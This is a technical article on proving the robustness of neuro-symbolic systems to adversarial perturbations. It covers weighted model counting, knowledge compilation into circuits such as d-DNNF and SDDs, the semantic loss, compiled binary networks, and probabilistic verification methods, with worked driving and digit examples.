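# Proving the robustness of systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning

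## What these systems compute and what it means for them to be robust

A neuro-symbolic system uses neural networks to predict symbols from raw input and a symbolic component to reason over those symbols. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Neural networks work well on images and sound, where nobody can write down by hand what a traffic light looks like. Rules suit the reasoning because a few lines of logic can express a traffic law or the addition of two numbers, and an engineer can read and check them. In a probabilistic neuro-symbolic system, the network assigns a probability to each symbol, and the system uses the rules to compute the probability of an answer. An influential example is DeepProbLog, a programming language in which a logic program takes some of its probabilities from neural networks (Manhaeve, Dumančić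 and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*).

A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can turn a neural network's right prediction into a wrong one. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. If the network's prediction feeds into a set of symbolic rules, the error may also change the answer the rules produce. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that engineers typically assemble industrial AI from separately designed modules, with no formal guarantee on the behaviour of the whole, and that errors then propagate from one module to the next. Robustness verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that no change up to a given size can cause such an error on a given input.

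### Two stages and a driving example

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, describe the computation in two stages. Let x be the input, for instance the pixels of a dashcam image, and let c be a list of concepts, the symbols that the network predicts and the rules use. In the first stage one or more networks compute p(c | x), the probability of each combination of concepts given the image. In the second stage a reasoning layer applies the rules K to obtain p(y | c; K), the probability of an answer y given the concepts. Adding up over all combinations gives the output of the whole system:

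p(y | x; K) = Σ over all c of p(y | c; K) · p(c | x)

Their running example has two networks that receive the same dashcam image. One is an object detector, which outputs a probability that the image contains a red light and a probability that there is a car in front. The other is an action selector, which outputs probabilities for accelerating and for braking. Two rules connect the four concepts:

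- (red light or car in front) implies brake
- accelerate if and only if not brake

The answer is the probability that both rules hold. It measures how well the selected action agrees with the detected scene and is not itself a driving command. Manginas and colleagues count the rules as satisfied when the probability exceeds 0.5.

### Counting the worlds that obey the rules

A possible world is one assignment of true or false to every concept. Four concepts allow sixteen worlds, of which five obey the driving rules. If the vehicle brakes, the second rule forbids accelerating and the first rule holds whatever the scene. That leaves four worlds. If the vehicle does not brake, it must accelerate, and there can be neither a red light nor a car in front. That leaves one world.

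The weighted model count (WMC) of a formula is the total probability of the worlds that satisfy it. Write φ for the formula and ω ⊨ φ for "world ω satisfies φ". When every concept v is an independent true-or-false variable with probability p(v), the definition reads:

WMC(φ) = Σ over ω ⊨ φ of [ Π over v true in ω of p(v) ] · [ Π over v false in ω of (1 − p(v)) ]

Manginas and colleagues illustrate it with p(accelerate) = 0.3, p(brake) = 0.7, p(red light) = 0.6 and p(car in front) = 0.8. With so few concepts, one can list the worlds by hand and see a choice that is not visible in the formula.

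| Action | Red light | Car in front | Weight if all four concepts are independent | Weight if the action is one softmax choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | yes | yes | 0.2352 | 0.336 |
| brake | yes | no | 0.0588 | 0.084 |
| brake | no | yes | 0.1568 | 0.224 |
| brake | no | no | 0.0392 | 0.056 |
| accelerate | no | no | 0.0072 | 0.024 |
| **Total** | | | **0.4972** | **0.724** |

The first column of weights follows the formula literally. For example, its top entry is the product of the probability of not accelerating (0.7), the probability of braking (0.7), 0.6 and 0.8. In the second column, accelerating and braking are the two outcomes of one softmax, a function at the end of a network that turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Braking then already means not accelerating, so the factor of 0.7 appears only once.

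The two totals fall on opposite sides of 0.5. On the first reading this image breaks the rules before anyone has altered a pixel, and on the second it satisfies them with room to spare. The gap comes from worlds that cannot occur. Independent variables give a probability of 0.21 to accelerating and braking at once and another 0.21 to doing neither, so that the answer could not exceed 0.58 even on an empty road. With a softmax the second rule holds automatically. The encoding is thus part of the specification, and a robustness proof for one encoding carries no weight for the other. In this case the softmax reading is the appropriate one. The action selector of Manginas and colleagues ends in a softmax, and the compiled form of their rules reduces to

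p(answer) = p(brake) + p(accelerate) · (1 − p(red light)) · (1 − p(car in front)),

which gives 0.724. (Compilation, the translation of rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications, is what makes the count practical when there are too many worlds to list.)

DeepProbLog has a construct for each case. A "neural fact" is a single true-or-false concept whose probability comes from a sigmoid, a function that maps a score into the range from 0 to 1. A "neural annotated disjunction" is a choice among several exclusive values whose probabilities come from a softmax. Manhaeve and colleagues use the second construct for MNIST addition, a common task in the field. The input is two or more images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network gives each image a distribution over the digits 0 to 9, and the rules compute the probability of each possible sum. *DPNL* (Valentin,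 Genevès and colleagues, 2026) covers both constructs with a more general definition, in which each concept can take any finite number of values. The probability of an answer is the sum, over all combinations of values that lead to it, of the product of those values' probabilities. This definition treats different concepts as independent, but not the values of a single concept.

### What the independence assumption costs

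Even on the softmax reading, the example multiplies the probabilities of a red light, a car in front and the action. This relies on the independence assumption, which is that once the image is given, the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its parts. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) explains that the assumption is appealing because a network needs to output only n numbers for n true-or-false concepts, whereas an unrestricted distribution would need a number for each of the 2ⁿ worlds.

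The independence assumption also limits which beliefs a network can represent. Suppose a network outputs one probability for a red lamp and one for a green lamp, and the rule is that the two lamps cannot both be on. Under independence, the rule holds with probability 1 − p(red) · p(green), which reaches 1 only if one of the two probabilities is zero. Training that rewards satisfying the rule therefore pushes the network towards certainty that one particular lamp is off, even where the image does not show which one. It would be sensible to give "only red" and "only green" a probability of one half each, but no independent distribution can do this. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, for every rule, an independent distribution satisfies it with certainty only when the distribution fixes some concepts at 0 or 1 and those fixed values alone make the rule true.

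Designers can avoid this. The follow-up *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) notes that the assumption greatly simplifies computation, but that there are tractable alternatives, such as mixtures of several independent distributions. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that concepts must be independent among the field's misconceptions and calls independence a modelling choice. The assumption has only a modest effect on verification, because a proof concerns the function the system computes, which is well defined whether or not red lights and stationary cars are independent on real roads. But it makes the 0.5 threshold less meaningful, since an overconfident network can keep its answer far from 0.5 without good reason.

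### Local robustness as a minimum and a maximum

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. For an input x and a perturbation size ε, the ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A system is locally robust at x if it gives the same answer for every x′ in that ball. The property is local because it covers only x and the inputs near it, so robustness at one frame of a video doesn't guarantee robustness at the next.

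Manginas and colleagues state the verification problem as the computation of two numbers for each possible answer y:

[ min p(y | x′), max p(y | x′) ] over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In the driving example, the system is robust at x if the minimum exceeds 0.5. A system with many possible answers, such as MNIST addition, returns the most probable one, and it is robust if the minimum for that answer exceeds the maximum for every other answer. Any system that passes this second test is robust, but the test is slightly too strict. A robust system can fail it because the minimum for one answer and the maximum for another may occur at different inputs.

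Nobody can find these extremes by trying inputs one at a time. Each colour image in the driving experiment of Manginas and colleagues has 240 by 320 pixels and three numbers per pixel, or 230,400 numbers in total. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 230,400 images to check.

### Proof and attack

Researchers usually test robustness by attacking the system. An attack program computes which direction to change each pixel's value to damage the answer most, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this while staying inside the ε-ball. A successful attack proves that the system is not robust by producing a counterexample that anyone can run through it, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because a better search might have succeeded.

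A verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the true minimum, while the lowest value an attack has found is an upper bound. The system is robust if the lower bound is above 0.5, and not robust if the upper bound is 0.5 or lower. Otherwise, settling the question requires a tighter bound from the verifier or the attack. Later sections describe how verifiers compute their bounds.

A verifier is sound if it never calls a system robust when it is not, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define completeness as returning "true" whenever the property is true. They point out that, by their definition, a program that attacks the system and answers "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, since a robust system has none. Such a program is not sound, and a safety argument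 needs soundness. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes answers "unknown", which makes it less useful but not misleading.

The rules of the annual competition for neural network verifiers reflect this order of priorities. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that breaks the property.

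Even a sound verifier can certify a property that the deployed network lacks, because verifiers analyse the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding makes its result depend on precision and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested certified properties that the deployed network did not have. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the result does not suggest that ordinary networks differ much from what was proved about them. But an attacker who controls the weights and knows the deployment environment could exploit the difference between the real-number function and the deployed network.

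### Why robust parts need not make a robust whole

Verifying each network separately can miss failures of the whole system, even though the rules never change, because the reasoning layer uses the networks' probabilities and not just their decisions. Moderate changes in two probabilities can combine into a large change in the answer. In the driving example, if the action selector gives accelerating a probability of 0.9 and the detector gives a red light and a car in front 0.1 each, the answer is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.829. If a perturbation then raises both detector outputs to 0.4, neither crosses 0.5, so a check of the detector alone would find its decisions unchanged. But the answer drops to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.424, and the system now reports a violation.

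A useful guarantee about the parts must therefore limit how far each probability can move. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) prove that when the concepts are independent given the input, the answer's distribution changes by at most the sum of the changes in the concepts' distributions. They measure change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. In the example, the two concepts change by 0.3 each, so the theorem allows a change of up to 0.6, and the actual change is 0.405. Chen and Zhao conclude that a probabilistic reasoning layer does not reduce robustness, which is right in the sense that the layer cannot amplify the total change. But the sum grows with the number of concepts. If twenty concepts each change by 0.02, the answer's distribution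 can change by up to 0.4 under the bound, which is enough to overturn many answers.

The same rules can also make the whole system more robust than its parts. In the original example, p(brake) is 0.7, and the formula for the answer adds a non-negative term to p(brake). As long as the action selector's output does not change, the answer cannot fall below 0.7, even if an attacker controls the detector completely, because a vehicle that brakes obeys the first rule whatever is on the road.

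Teso (2019), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, constructed a case in which one rule has both effects. Two images show a 1 and a 4, and the system knows that the digits sum to 5. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for 2. The second image is nearly illegible, and its four candidate digits get about a quarter each, with a tiny lead for 4. Without the rule, the system returns the right pair with a probability of only about 0.226. With the rule, it discards all pairs that do not sum to 5, rescales the rest, and returns the right pair with a probability of about 0.9. An attack on the first image then swaps its probabilities, so that 2 gets 0.9. Without the rule, the system now returns 2 and 4, with one digit wrong. With the rule, it returns 2 and 3, again with a probability of about 0.9, and both digits are wrong. The rule is still true,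 but the system uses it to infer the second digit from the first, which the network now misreads. Teso concludes that the model as a whole needs to be robust. His system also rescales probabilities, a step that Chen and Zhao's theorem does not cover and that can magnify small changes when few pairs satisfy the rule.

Experimental results are also mixed. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) trained and attacked pairs of models with the same neural front end. One model in each pair followed it with more neural layers, and the other with a program in Scallop, a neuro-symbolic language. The Scallop versions resisted the attacks better on tasks with a known operation, such as adding the digits in several images. They did worse, even at equal accuracy, where the network had learned a shortcut, meaning that it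 reached right answers through concepts that did not mean what their names suggest.

Shortcuts also limit what a robustness proof guarantees. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Its network has learned to label pedestrians as red lights, but the system's decisions are still correct, and a verifier could prove them robust. If an engineer reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the vehicle might not stop for them. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out because it only covers the old rules.

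Verifying the parts separately can also fail to prove that a robust system is robust. Both networks in the driving example receive the same image, so a perturbation that raises p(red light) as far as possible may leave p(car in front) unchanged. Bounding each concept separately ignores this link and combines worst cases that no single image can produce. The lowest answer over separately bounded concepts can therefore be well below the minimum over images x′ in the formal statement.

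## Knowledge compilation turns rules into arithmetic circuits, 2002 to 2020

The four driving concepts give sixteen possible worlds, few enough to list by hand. Each further concept doubles the number, so a system with fifty concepts has about 10¹⁵ worlds, and reasoning through them one by one would be too slow. The usual solution is knowledge compilation. A program called a compiler translates the rules into a circuit once, and the system then computes the answer for each new image in a single pass through that circuit.

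### Why counting worlds is hard

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether at least one world satisfies a formula. Model counting is to find how many worlds do, and weighted model counting (WMC) is to find their total probability. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is zero. The complexity class #P contains every problem of counting solutions where a computer can check a single proposed solution quickly. Valiant proved in 1979 that model counting is #P-complete, as Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) recall in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*. A polynomial-time algorithm for model counting would therefore yield one for every problem in #P.

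WMC is at least as hard as counting the worlds that obey a formula. If each of n concepts has probability 1/2, every world has weight 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the WMC by 2ⁿ gives the count. Approximation does not help in the worst case, since even approximating the WMC with a probabilistic guarantee on the relative error is NP-hard.

Compilation moves the difficult computation to an earlier stage. The rules of a neuro-symbolic system stay the same from one image to the next, and only the concept probabilities change, so the system can compile the rules once and reuse the circuit. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) describes the aim as doing as much of the work as possible offline and amortizing it over all later queries. The paper also recalls a classical result that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method can turn every formula into a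 circuit of polynomial size on which one can test in polynomial time whether a given clause follows. If the conjecture holds, some rule sets have only very large circuits of this kind. Many practical rule sets have compact ones because the same subproblems recur in them, and the circuit needs to contain each only once.

### When AND becomes multiplication and OR becomes addition

Compilers start from negation normal form (NNF). An NNF circuit is a graph whose leaves are concepts, negated concepts or the constants true and false, and whose inner nodes are AND and OR gates, so negation occurs only at the leaves. The size of a circuit is its number of edges. Any formula built from AND, OR and NOT has an NNF circuit at most twice its size, but converting a formula to NNF doesn't by itself make counting easier.

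Replacing OR by addition and AND by multiplication does not generally give the probability of a formula, as a small example from Maene and colleagues shows. Take "(a or b) and (not b or c)", with probabilities 0.5 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.25 for c. Four worlds satisfy it, and their weights add up to 0.475. The replacement instead gives (0.5 + 0.1) · (0.9 + 0.25) = 0.69, and its second bracket comes to 1.15, which is not a valid probability. Addition fails because "not b" and "c" can both be true, and the sum counts such worlds twice. Multiplication fails because both brackets depend on b. Even with the correct probabilities for the brackets, 0.55 and 0.925, the product would be about 0.509 rather than 0.475.

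Two properties of the circuit rule out these errors:

- **Decomposability**: the inputs of an AND gate have no concepts in common. When the concepts are independent, the inputs are then independent events, and their probabilities multiply.
- **Determinism**: no two inputs of an OR gate can be true in the same world. The inputs are then mutually exclusive events, and their probabilities add.

Splitting the example on b produces a circuit with both properties. If b is true, the formula reduces to c, and if b is false, it reduces to a. The formula is therefore equivalent to "(b and c) or (not b and a)", and the replacement now gives 0.1 · 0.25 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.475. In such a circuit of any depth, the leaves have the right probabilities and each gate computes the right probability from its inputs, so the root's probability is also right. The computation visits each edge once, so it takes time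 linear in the circuit's size.

A third property, smoothness, requires all inputs of an OR gate to mention the same concepts. It matters when counting worlds by giving every leaf the value 1. The circuit above then yields 2, although four worlds satisfy the formula, because "b and c" holds in two worlds, one with a true and one with a false, and "not b and a" likewise holds whether c is true or false. A compiler can fix this by adding "and (a or not a)" to the first branch and "and (c or not c)" to the second. With probabilities, the fix doesn't change the result, since the added factor is p + (1 − p) = 1. Smoothing takes at most quadratic time, according to Darwiche (2022) in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, whereas decomposability and determinism are hard to achieve together.

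*Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) calls decomposability and determinism jointly necessary and sufficient for computing the WMC and its gradients in linear time. But Darwiche gives sum-product networks as an example of arithmetic circuits that lack determinism, still compute correct marginal probabilities, and can be exponentially smaller. Their designers usually learn the constants from data. A compiler that gives up determinism also has to search for suitable constants, while one that keeps it can use the probabilities it already has.

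### The 2002 map and the price of each property

By 2002 researchers had proposed many kinds of compiled circuit, often for unrelated purposes. Darwiche and Marquis compared more than a dozen of them by which queries they support in polynomial time and by how succinct they are. One kind is at least as succinct as another if every circuit of the second kind has an equivalent of the first kind that is at most polynomially larger. They advise listing the operations an application needs and then choosing the most succinct kind that supports them all.

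The map covers eight queries, including satisfiability, counting, and whether two circuits are equivalent. Of determinism, smoothness, and decomposability, only decomposability makes any of these queries tractable on its own. It makes three tractable, and adding determinism makes counting tractable too, and with it WMC. The table shows the kinds of circuit that matter most for neuro-symbolic systems, including the sentential decision diagram (SDD), which Darwiche introduced in 2011.

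| Kind of circuit | Requirement | What one can do in polynomial time | Price in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNNF | Decomposability | Test satisfiability, test whether a clause follows, list the satisfying worlds | More compact than all the kinds below |
| d-DNNF | Decomposability and determinism | Also count worlds, compute the WMC and test whether the formula is always true | Exponentially larger than DNNF for some formulas |
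| SDD | Stronger forms of both, arranged along a fixed tree of concepts | Also negate a circuit, join two circuits by AND or OR, and test equivalence | Exponentially larger than d-DNNF for some formulas |
| OBDD (ordered binary decision diagram) | Tests one concept at a time, in a fixed order | The same as for an SDD | Exponentially larger than SDD for some formulas |
| List of worlds | Every satisfying world written out | All eight queries | One entry for each world |

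The last row is the method from the previous section, which used a table to list the five worlds that obey the driving rules. If a rule required only "brake" and left twenty other concepts open, the list would have more than a million entries, while a circuit would need only a single leaf.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a circuit in which every OR gate has the form "(X and α) or (not X and β)" for some concept X. Like a step in a flowchart, each gate tests X and continues with α if X is true or β if it is false. In an OBDD the tests come in the same order on every path. An SDD generalises this by testing whole formulas. Each OR gate has the form "(p₁ and s₁) or (p₂ and s₂) or …", and exactly one of the p's is true in any world. A vtree, which is a binary tree with the concepts at its leaves, determines which concepts may occur in the p's and which in the s's. If the vtree leans entirely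 to one side, the SDD is an OBDD.

According to the map, someone who needs only the WMC should choose d-DNNF, since it is more compact. SDDs have a practical advantage in that a compiler can build one for each rule and then join them. Joining two SDDs of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s · t. A long chain of joins can still take exponential time, because each result may be larger than the one before.

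### Compiling the driving rules

The driving rules are small enough to compile by hand.

1. Rewrite both rules in negation normal form. "(Red light or car in front) implies brake" becomes "(not red light and not car in front) or brake". "Accelerate if and only if not brake" becomes "(accelerate and not brake) or (brake and not accelerate)".
2. Look for shared concepts. Both rules mention braking, so joining them with an AND gate would violate decomposability. Darwiche and Marquis give the general remedy, which is to consider each assignment to the shared concepts separately, simplify both parts under it, and join the results with an OR gate.
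3. Suppose "brake" is true. The first rule then holds, and the second reduces to "not accelerate". This case contributes "brake and not accelerate".
4. Suppose "brake" is false. The first rule reduces to "not red light and not car in front", and the second to "accelerate". This case contributes "not brake and accelerate and not red light and not car in front".

The compiled circuit is an OR of the two cases. It is deterministic because "brake" is true in one case and false in the other, and decomposable because no concept occurs twice in a case. It is not smooth because the braking case does not mention the red light or the car. This does not change the result, since each missing concept's probability and that of its negation sum to 1.

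Accelerating and braking are the two outcomes of one softmax, so the negated action leaves get the weight 1 when arithmetic replaces the gates. The circuit then computes the polynomial from the previous section, which Manginas and colleagues read off their minimised SDD:

p = (1 − car) · (1 − red) · accelerate + brake

Substituting their probabilities gives 0.2 · 0.4 · 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.024 + 0.7 = 0.724, which matches the sum over the five worlds.

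The polynomial expands to brake + accelerate − accelerate · red − accelerate · car + accelerate · red · car. No variable is squared, which makes the polynomial multilinear. Every compiled circuit of this kind computes a multilinear polynomial because of decomposability. The two inputs of a multiplication never share a variable, so a power such as red² cannot arise.

Maene and colleagues use an identity that leads to the same conclusion without mentioning circuits. Write φ | x for the formula φ with concept x set to true, and φ | ¬x for φ with x set to false. Every world makes x either true or false, so

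WMC(φ) = p(x) · WMC(φ | x) + (1 − p(x)) · WMC(φ | ¬x).

Neither WMC on the right depends on p(x), so if the other probabilities stay fixed, the answer is a linear function of p(x) with slope WMC(φ | x) − WMC(φ | ¬x). In the example, the slope for the red light is 0.7 − 0.76 = −0.06. Both terms are probabilities, so the slope always lies between −1 and 1, and changing one concept's probability by 0.1 changes the answer by at most 0.1. When the probabilities of several concepts vary, the function is no longer linear, because the slope for one concept depends on the probabilities of the others. If there were certainly no car in front, the slope for the red light would be −0.3, five times as steep.

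### Circuits as layers of a network

Training a network by gradient descent requires the derivative of the output with respect to every weight. Additions and multiplications have simple derivatives, so a compiled circuit can pass the gradient back to the network that feeds it. Two systems used this at almost the same time.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, used the circuit to compute a penalty during training. The semantic loss of a formula is proportional to −log WMC, where the network's outputs supply the probabilities. It is zero when the formula is satisfied with probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For the driving example it would be −ln 0.724, or about 0.32. The training program multiplies the semantic loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary loss. One pass up the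 circuit computes the WMC and one pass down computes all the derivatives, each in time linear in the size of the circuit.

The semantic loss depends only on which worlds satisfy the rule, not on how the rule is written. Fuzzy logic, a common alternative, replaces each logical connective with an arithmetic formula, so two equivalent versions of a rule can give different losses. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy encodings of the rule that exactly one class is correct. One was constant and the other nearly constant, and neither provided a useful training signal.

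In the paper's hardest tests, a network had to produce an object with internal structure. One test gave it a four-by-four grid of points with some connections missing and required it to mark the connections on the shortest path between two points. Training with the semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths between the right points from 7.0% to 69.9%. The share of entirely correct answers rose from 5.6% to 28.5%, while accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. In the other test, the network predicted how people rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others, and the share of outputs that were valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. A penalty during training encourages a network to obey a rule but does not guarantee that it will, and about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were still invalid. The experiments did not test how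 the outputs respond to perturbed inputs.

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, placed the circuit inside the system, where it computes the answer itself. As *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out, the semantic loss works only with propositional logic, whose formulas refer to a fixed set of concepts, while DeepProbLog programs contain general rules with variables, such as "X calls if there is an alarm and X hears it". DeepProbLog gets from such a program to a probability in four steps. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate them with the probability that Mary calls, given a 0.2 chance of an earthquake, a 0.1 chance of a burglary and a 0.5 chance that Mary hears the alarm:

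1. Grounding replaces the variables by the individuals that matter to the query. Only the rules and facts about the alarm and Mary remain. If the program needs a neural network's prediction, it runs the network at this point.
2. The program rewrites the ground rules as one formula, "Mary hears the alarm and (burglary or earthquake)".
3. A compiler turns the formula into an SDD. To achieve determinism, it has to separate the overlapping causes, for instance into "earthquake" and "burglary but no earthquake".
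4. The program evaluates the SDD from the leaves up, which gives 0.5 · (0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1) = 0.14.

For training, DeepProbLog labels each leaf with its probability and the derivatives of that probability. Addition gates add the probabilities and add the derivatives. Multiplication gates multiply the probabilities and apply the product rule to the derivatives. In the alarm example, the derivative of the answer's probability is 0.45 with respect to the probability of an earthquake and 0.4 with respect to that of a burglary.

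The same mechanism lets a network learn concepts that nobody has labelled. In another example by Manhaeve and colleagues, a player flips two coins and draws a red or blue ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The network sees pictures of the coins, but the training data record only wins and losses. At one point in training, the network gives the first coin a 0.9 chance of heads and the second a 0.2 chance, and the circuit computes a winning probability of 0.96. The derivative of that probability with respect to the chance of heads is 0.4 for the first coin and 0.05 for the second. It is smaller for the second coin because that coin decides the game only if the first coin shows tails and the ball is blue, which is unlikely. Ordinary backpropagation then uses these derivatives to compute gradients for the network's weights.

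Researchers still build on this design. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) applies it to ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the classes and relations in a domain. The compiled circuit in its running example is smooth, decomposable and deterministic, and it accepts exactly the assignments that are consistent with the ontology.

### Compiling the network instead of the rules

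A more ambitious use of compilation is to turn the neural network itself into a logical circuit, so that one can compute its robustness exactly instead of bounding it. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) developed methods for explaining and verifying classifiers in compiled form. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) applied these methods to image classifiers in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*.

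Their method needs a network in which every signal is 0 or 1. The inputs are black or white pixels, and each neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights can be real numbers, but each neuron still computes a logical formula. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52 computes "(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)". The compiler translates each neuron into a circuit, connects the circuits in the same way as the neurons, and compiles the result into an SDD.

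Even a single neuron with n inputs may need an exact OBDD with on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights and the threshold are integers whose absolute values sum to W, on the order of n · W nodes are enough. Real weights can be rounded and scaled to integers, but each extra decimal digit multiplies W by ten. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on single neurons with 256 inputs that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. One digit of precision gave about 97.8% accuracy, and two digits gave 98.6%. With five digits, the compiler ran out of memory in all ten trials.

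For whole networks, Shi and colleagues used 16 by 16 pixel images of handwritten digits, reduced to black and white. The networks had two convolutional layers, with filters of 3 by 3 and 2 by 2, and one output neuron that decided between two digits. They were trained with smooth activations, which were then replaced with thresholds. A network that separated zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy became an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. Two further networks with the same architecture were both trained to tell ones from twos and differed only in the random seed used in training.

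| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| SDD size | 3,653 | 440 |
| Average robustness over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |

Robustness here is the smallest number of pixel flips that changes the network's decision, whereas the ℓ∞ measure of the previous section allows a small change to every pixel. For one image, an algorithm can find this number in time linear in the size of an OBDD. Averaging it over all 2²⁵⁶ images takes longer and relies on the operations that SDDs support. Let h₁ be the set of images that the network classifies as, say, a one. Let h₂ be the images in h₁ that remain in h₁ after any single pixel flips, h₃ the images in h₂ that remain in h₂ after any single flip, and so on. The images in hₖ but not in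 hₖ₊₁ have robustness exactly k. The program represents each set as an SDD, counts its members, and weights each count by k. It then repeats the procedure for the other digit.

The comparison shows that two networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ threefold in average robustness over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. But almost all of these images look like random noise, so the average over test images is the better guide to practice, and the gap in that average is smaller. For network 2, flipping a single pixel changed the decision on some test images.

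Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) simplified the networks further in *BDD4BNN*, using binarized networks, whose weights also take only one bit each. A neuron in such a network checks whether enough of its inputs have the right value, and *BDD4BNN* encodes these conditions as BDDs. An alternative that avoids counting goes back to *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which translates a binarized network into a satisfiability problem so that a SAT solver can search for one adversarial input. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such methods inherently scale better than compilation, because finding one solution is easier than counting all of them, but these methods support fewer kinds of analysis.

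Compilation did not extend to ordinary networks because their inputs and internal signals are real numbers, so the network is not a logical formula over a manageable set of true-or-false variables. Writing the numbers in binary would not solve the problem, as the failure at five digits of weight precision suggests. Verifying a binarized version of an ordinary network does not verify the original either, because the inputs on which one version violates a property are generally not those on which the other does, as Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) note in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. Neuro-symbolic verification has therefore continued to use compilation only for the rules.

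### Counting without compiling the network

Later methods also measure how often an ordinary network fails, but without a compiled circuit. They compute the probability that a randomly drawn input violates a property, which is different from the concept probabilities that a network outputs for a single image. This probability is more informative than a verdict of "robust" or "not robust", since a network that fails on one input in a billion may be acceptable where one that fails on 5% is not.

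Marzari and colleagues define #DNN-Verification as the problem of counting the inputs on which a network violates a property, and they prove it #P-complete. Their exact algorithm uses an existing verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains any violations and whether it contains any safe inputs. If it contains both, the algorithm splits the region in half and checks each half the same way. This took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and it did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five inputs. A randomised version estimates the share of violating inputs from a few branches of the search. It took about four hours per network on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. For one of these networks, it placed the share between 2.35% and 5.22% with at least 99%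 confidence. The randomised version is not strictly sound, because its bounds have a small chance of being wrong.

Weighted model integration extends WMC to formulas that mix true-or-false concepts with inequalities between real numbers. Like WMC, it sums over truth assignments, but each term is the integral of a density over the region where the inequalities hold. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, in *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, propose it as a single way to represent networks, rules and random inputs. It suits networks with ReLU activations, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once an assignment fixes which neurons are active, the network is a linear function on the corresponding region. The approach can in principle cover an entire neuro-symbolic system, and one of their examples is a security gate where two networks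 feed a decision procedure. But the number of activation patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and computing the volume of even one region is #P-hard in general. The paper reports no running times.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, obtained guaranteed results much faster by computing bounds on the probability that an input satisfies a property, instead of an exact count. Their algorithm divides the input space into boxes and bounds the network's output over each one. If these output bounds show that every input in a box satisfies the property, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the overall probability. If they show that every input violates it, the algorithm subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. It splits the undecided boxes further, starting with the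 most probable, until the probability bounds are tight enough to settle the question. Because the boxes do not overlap, their probabilities can be added, as at a deterministic OR gate. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound method.

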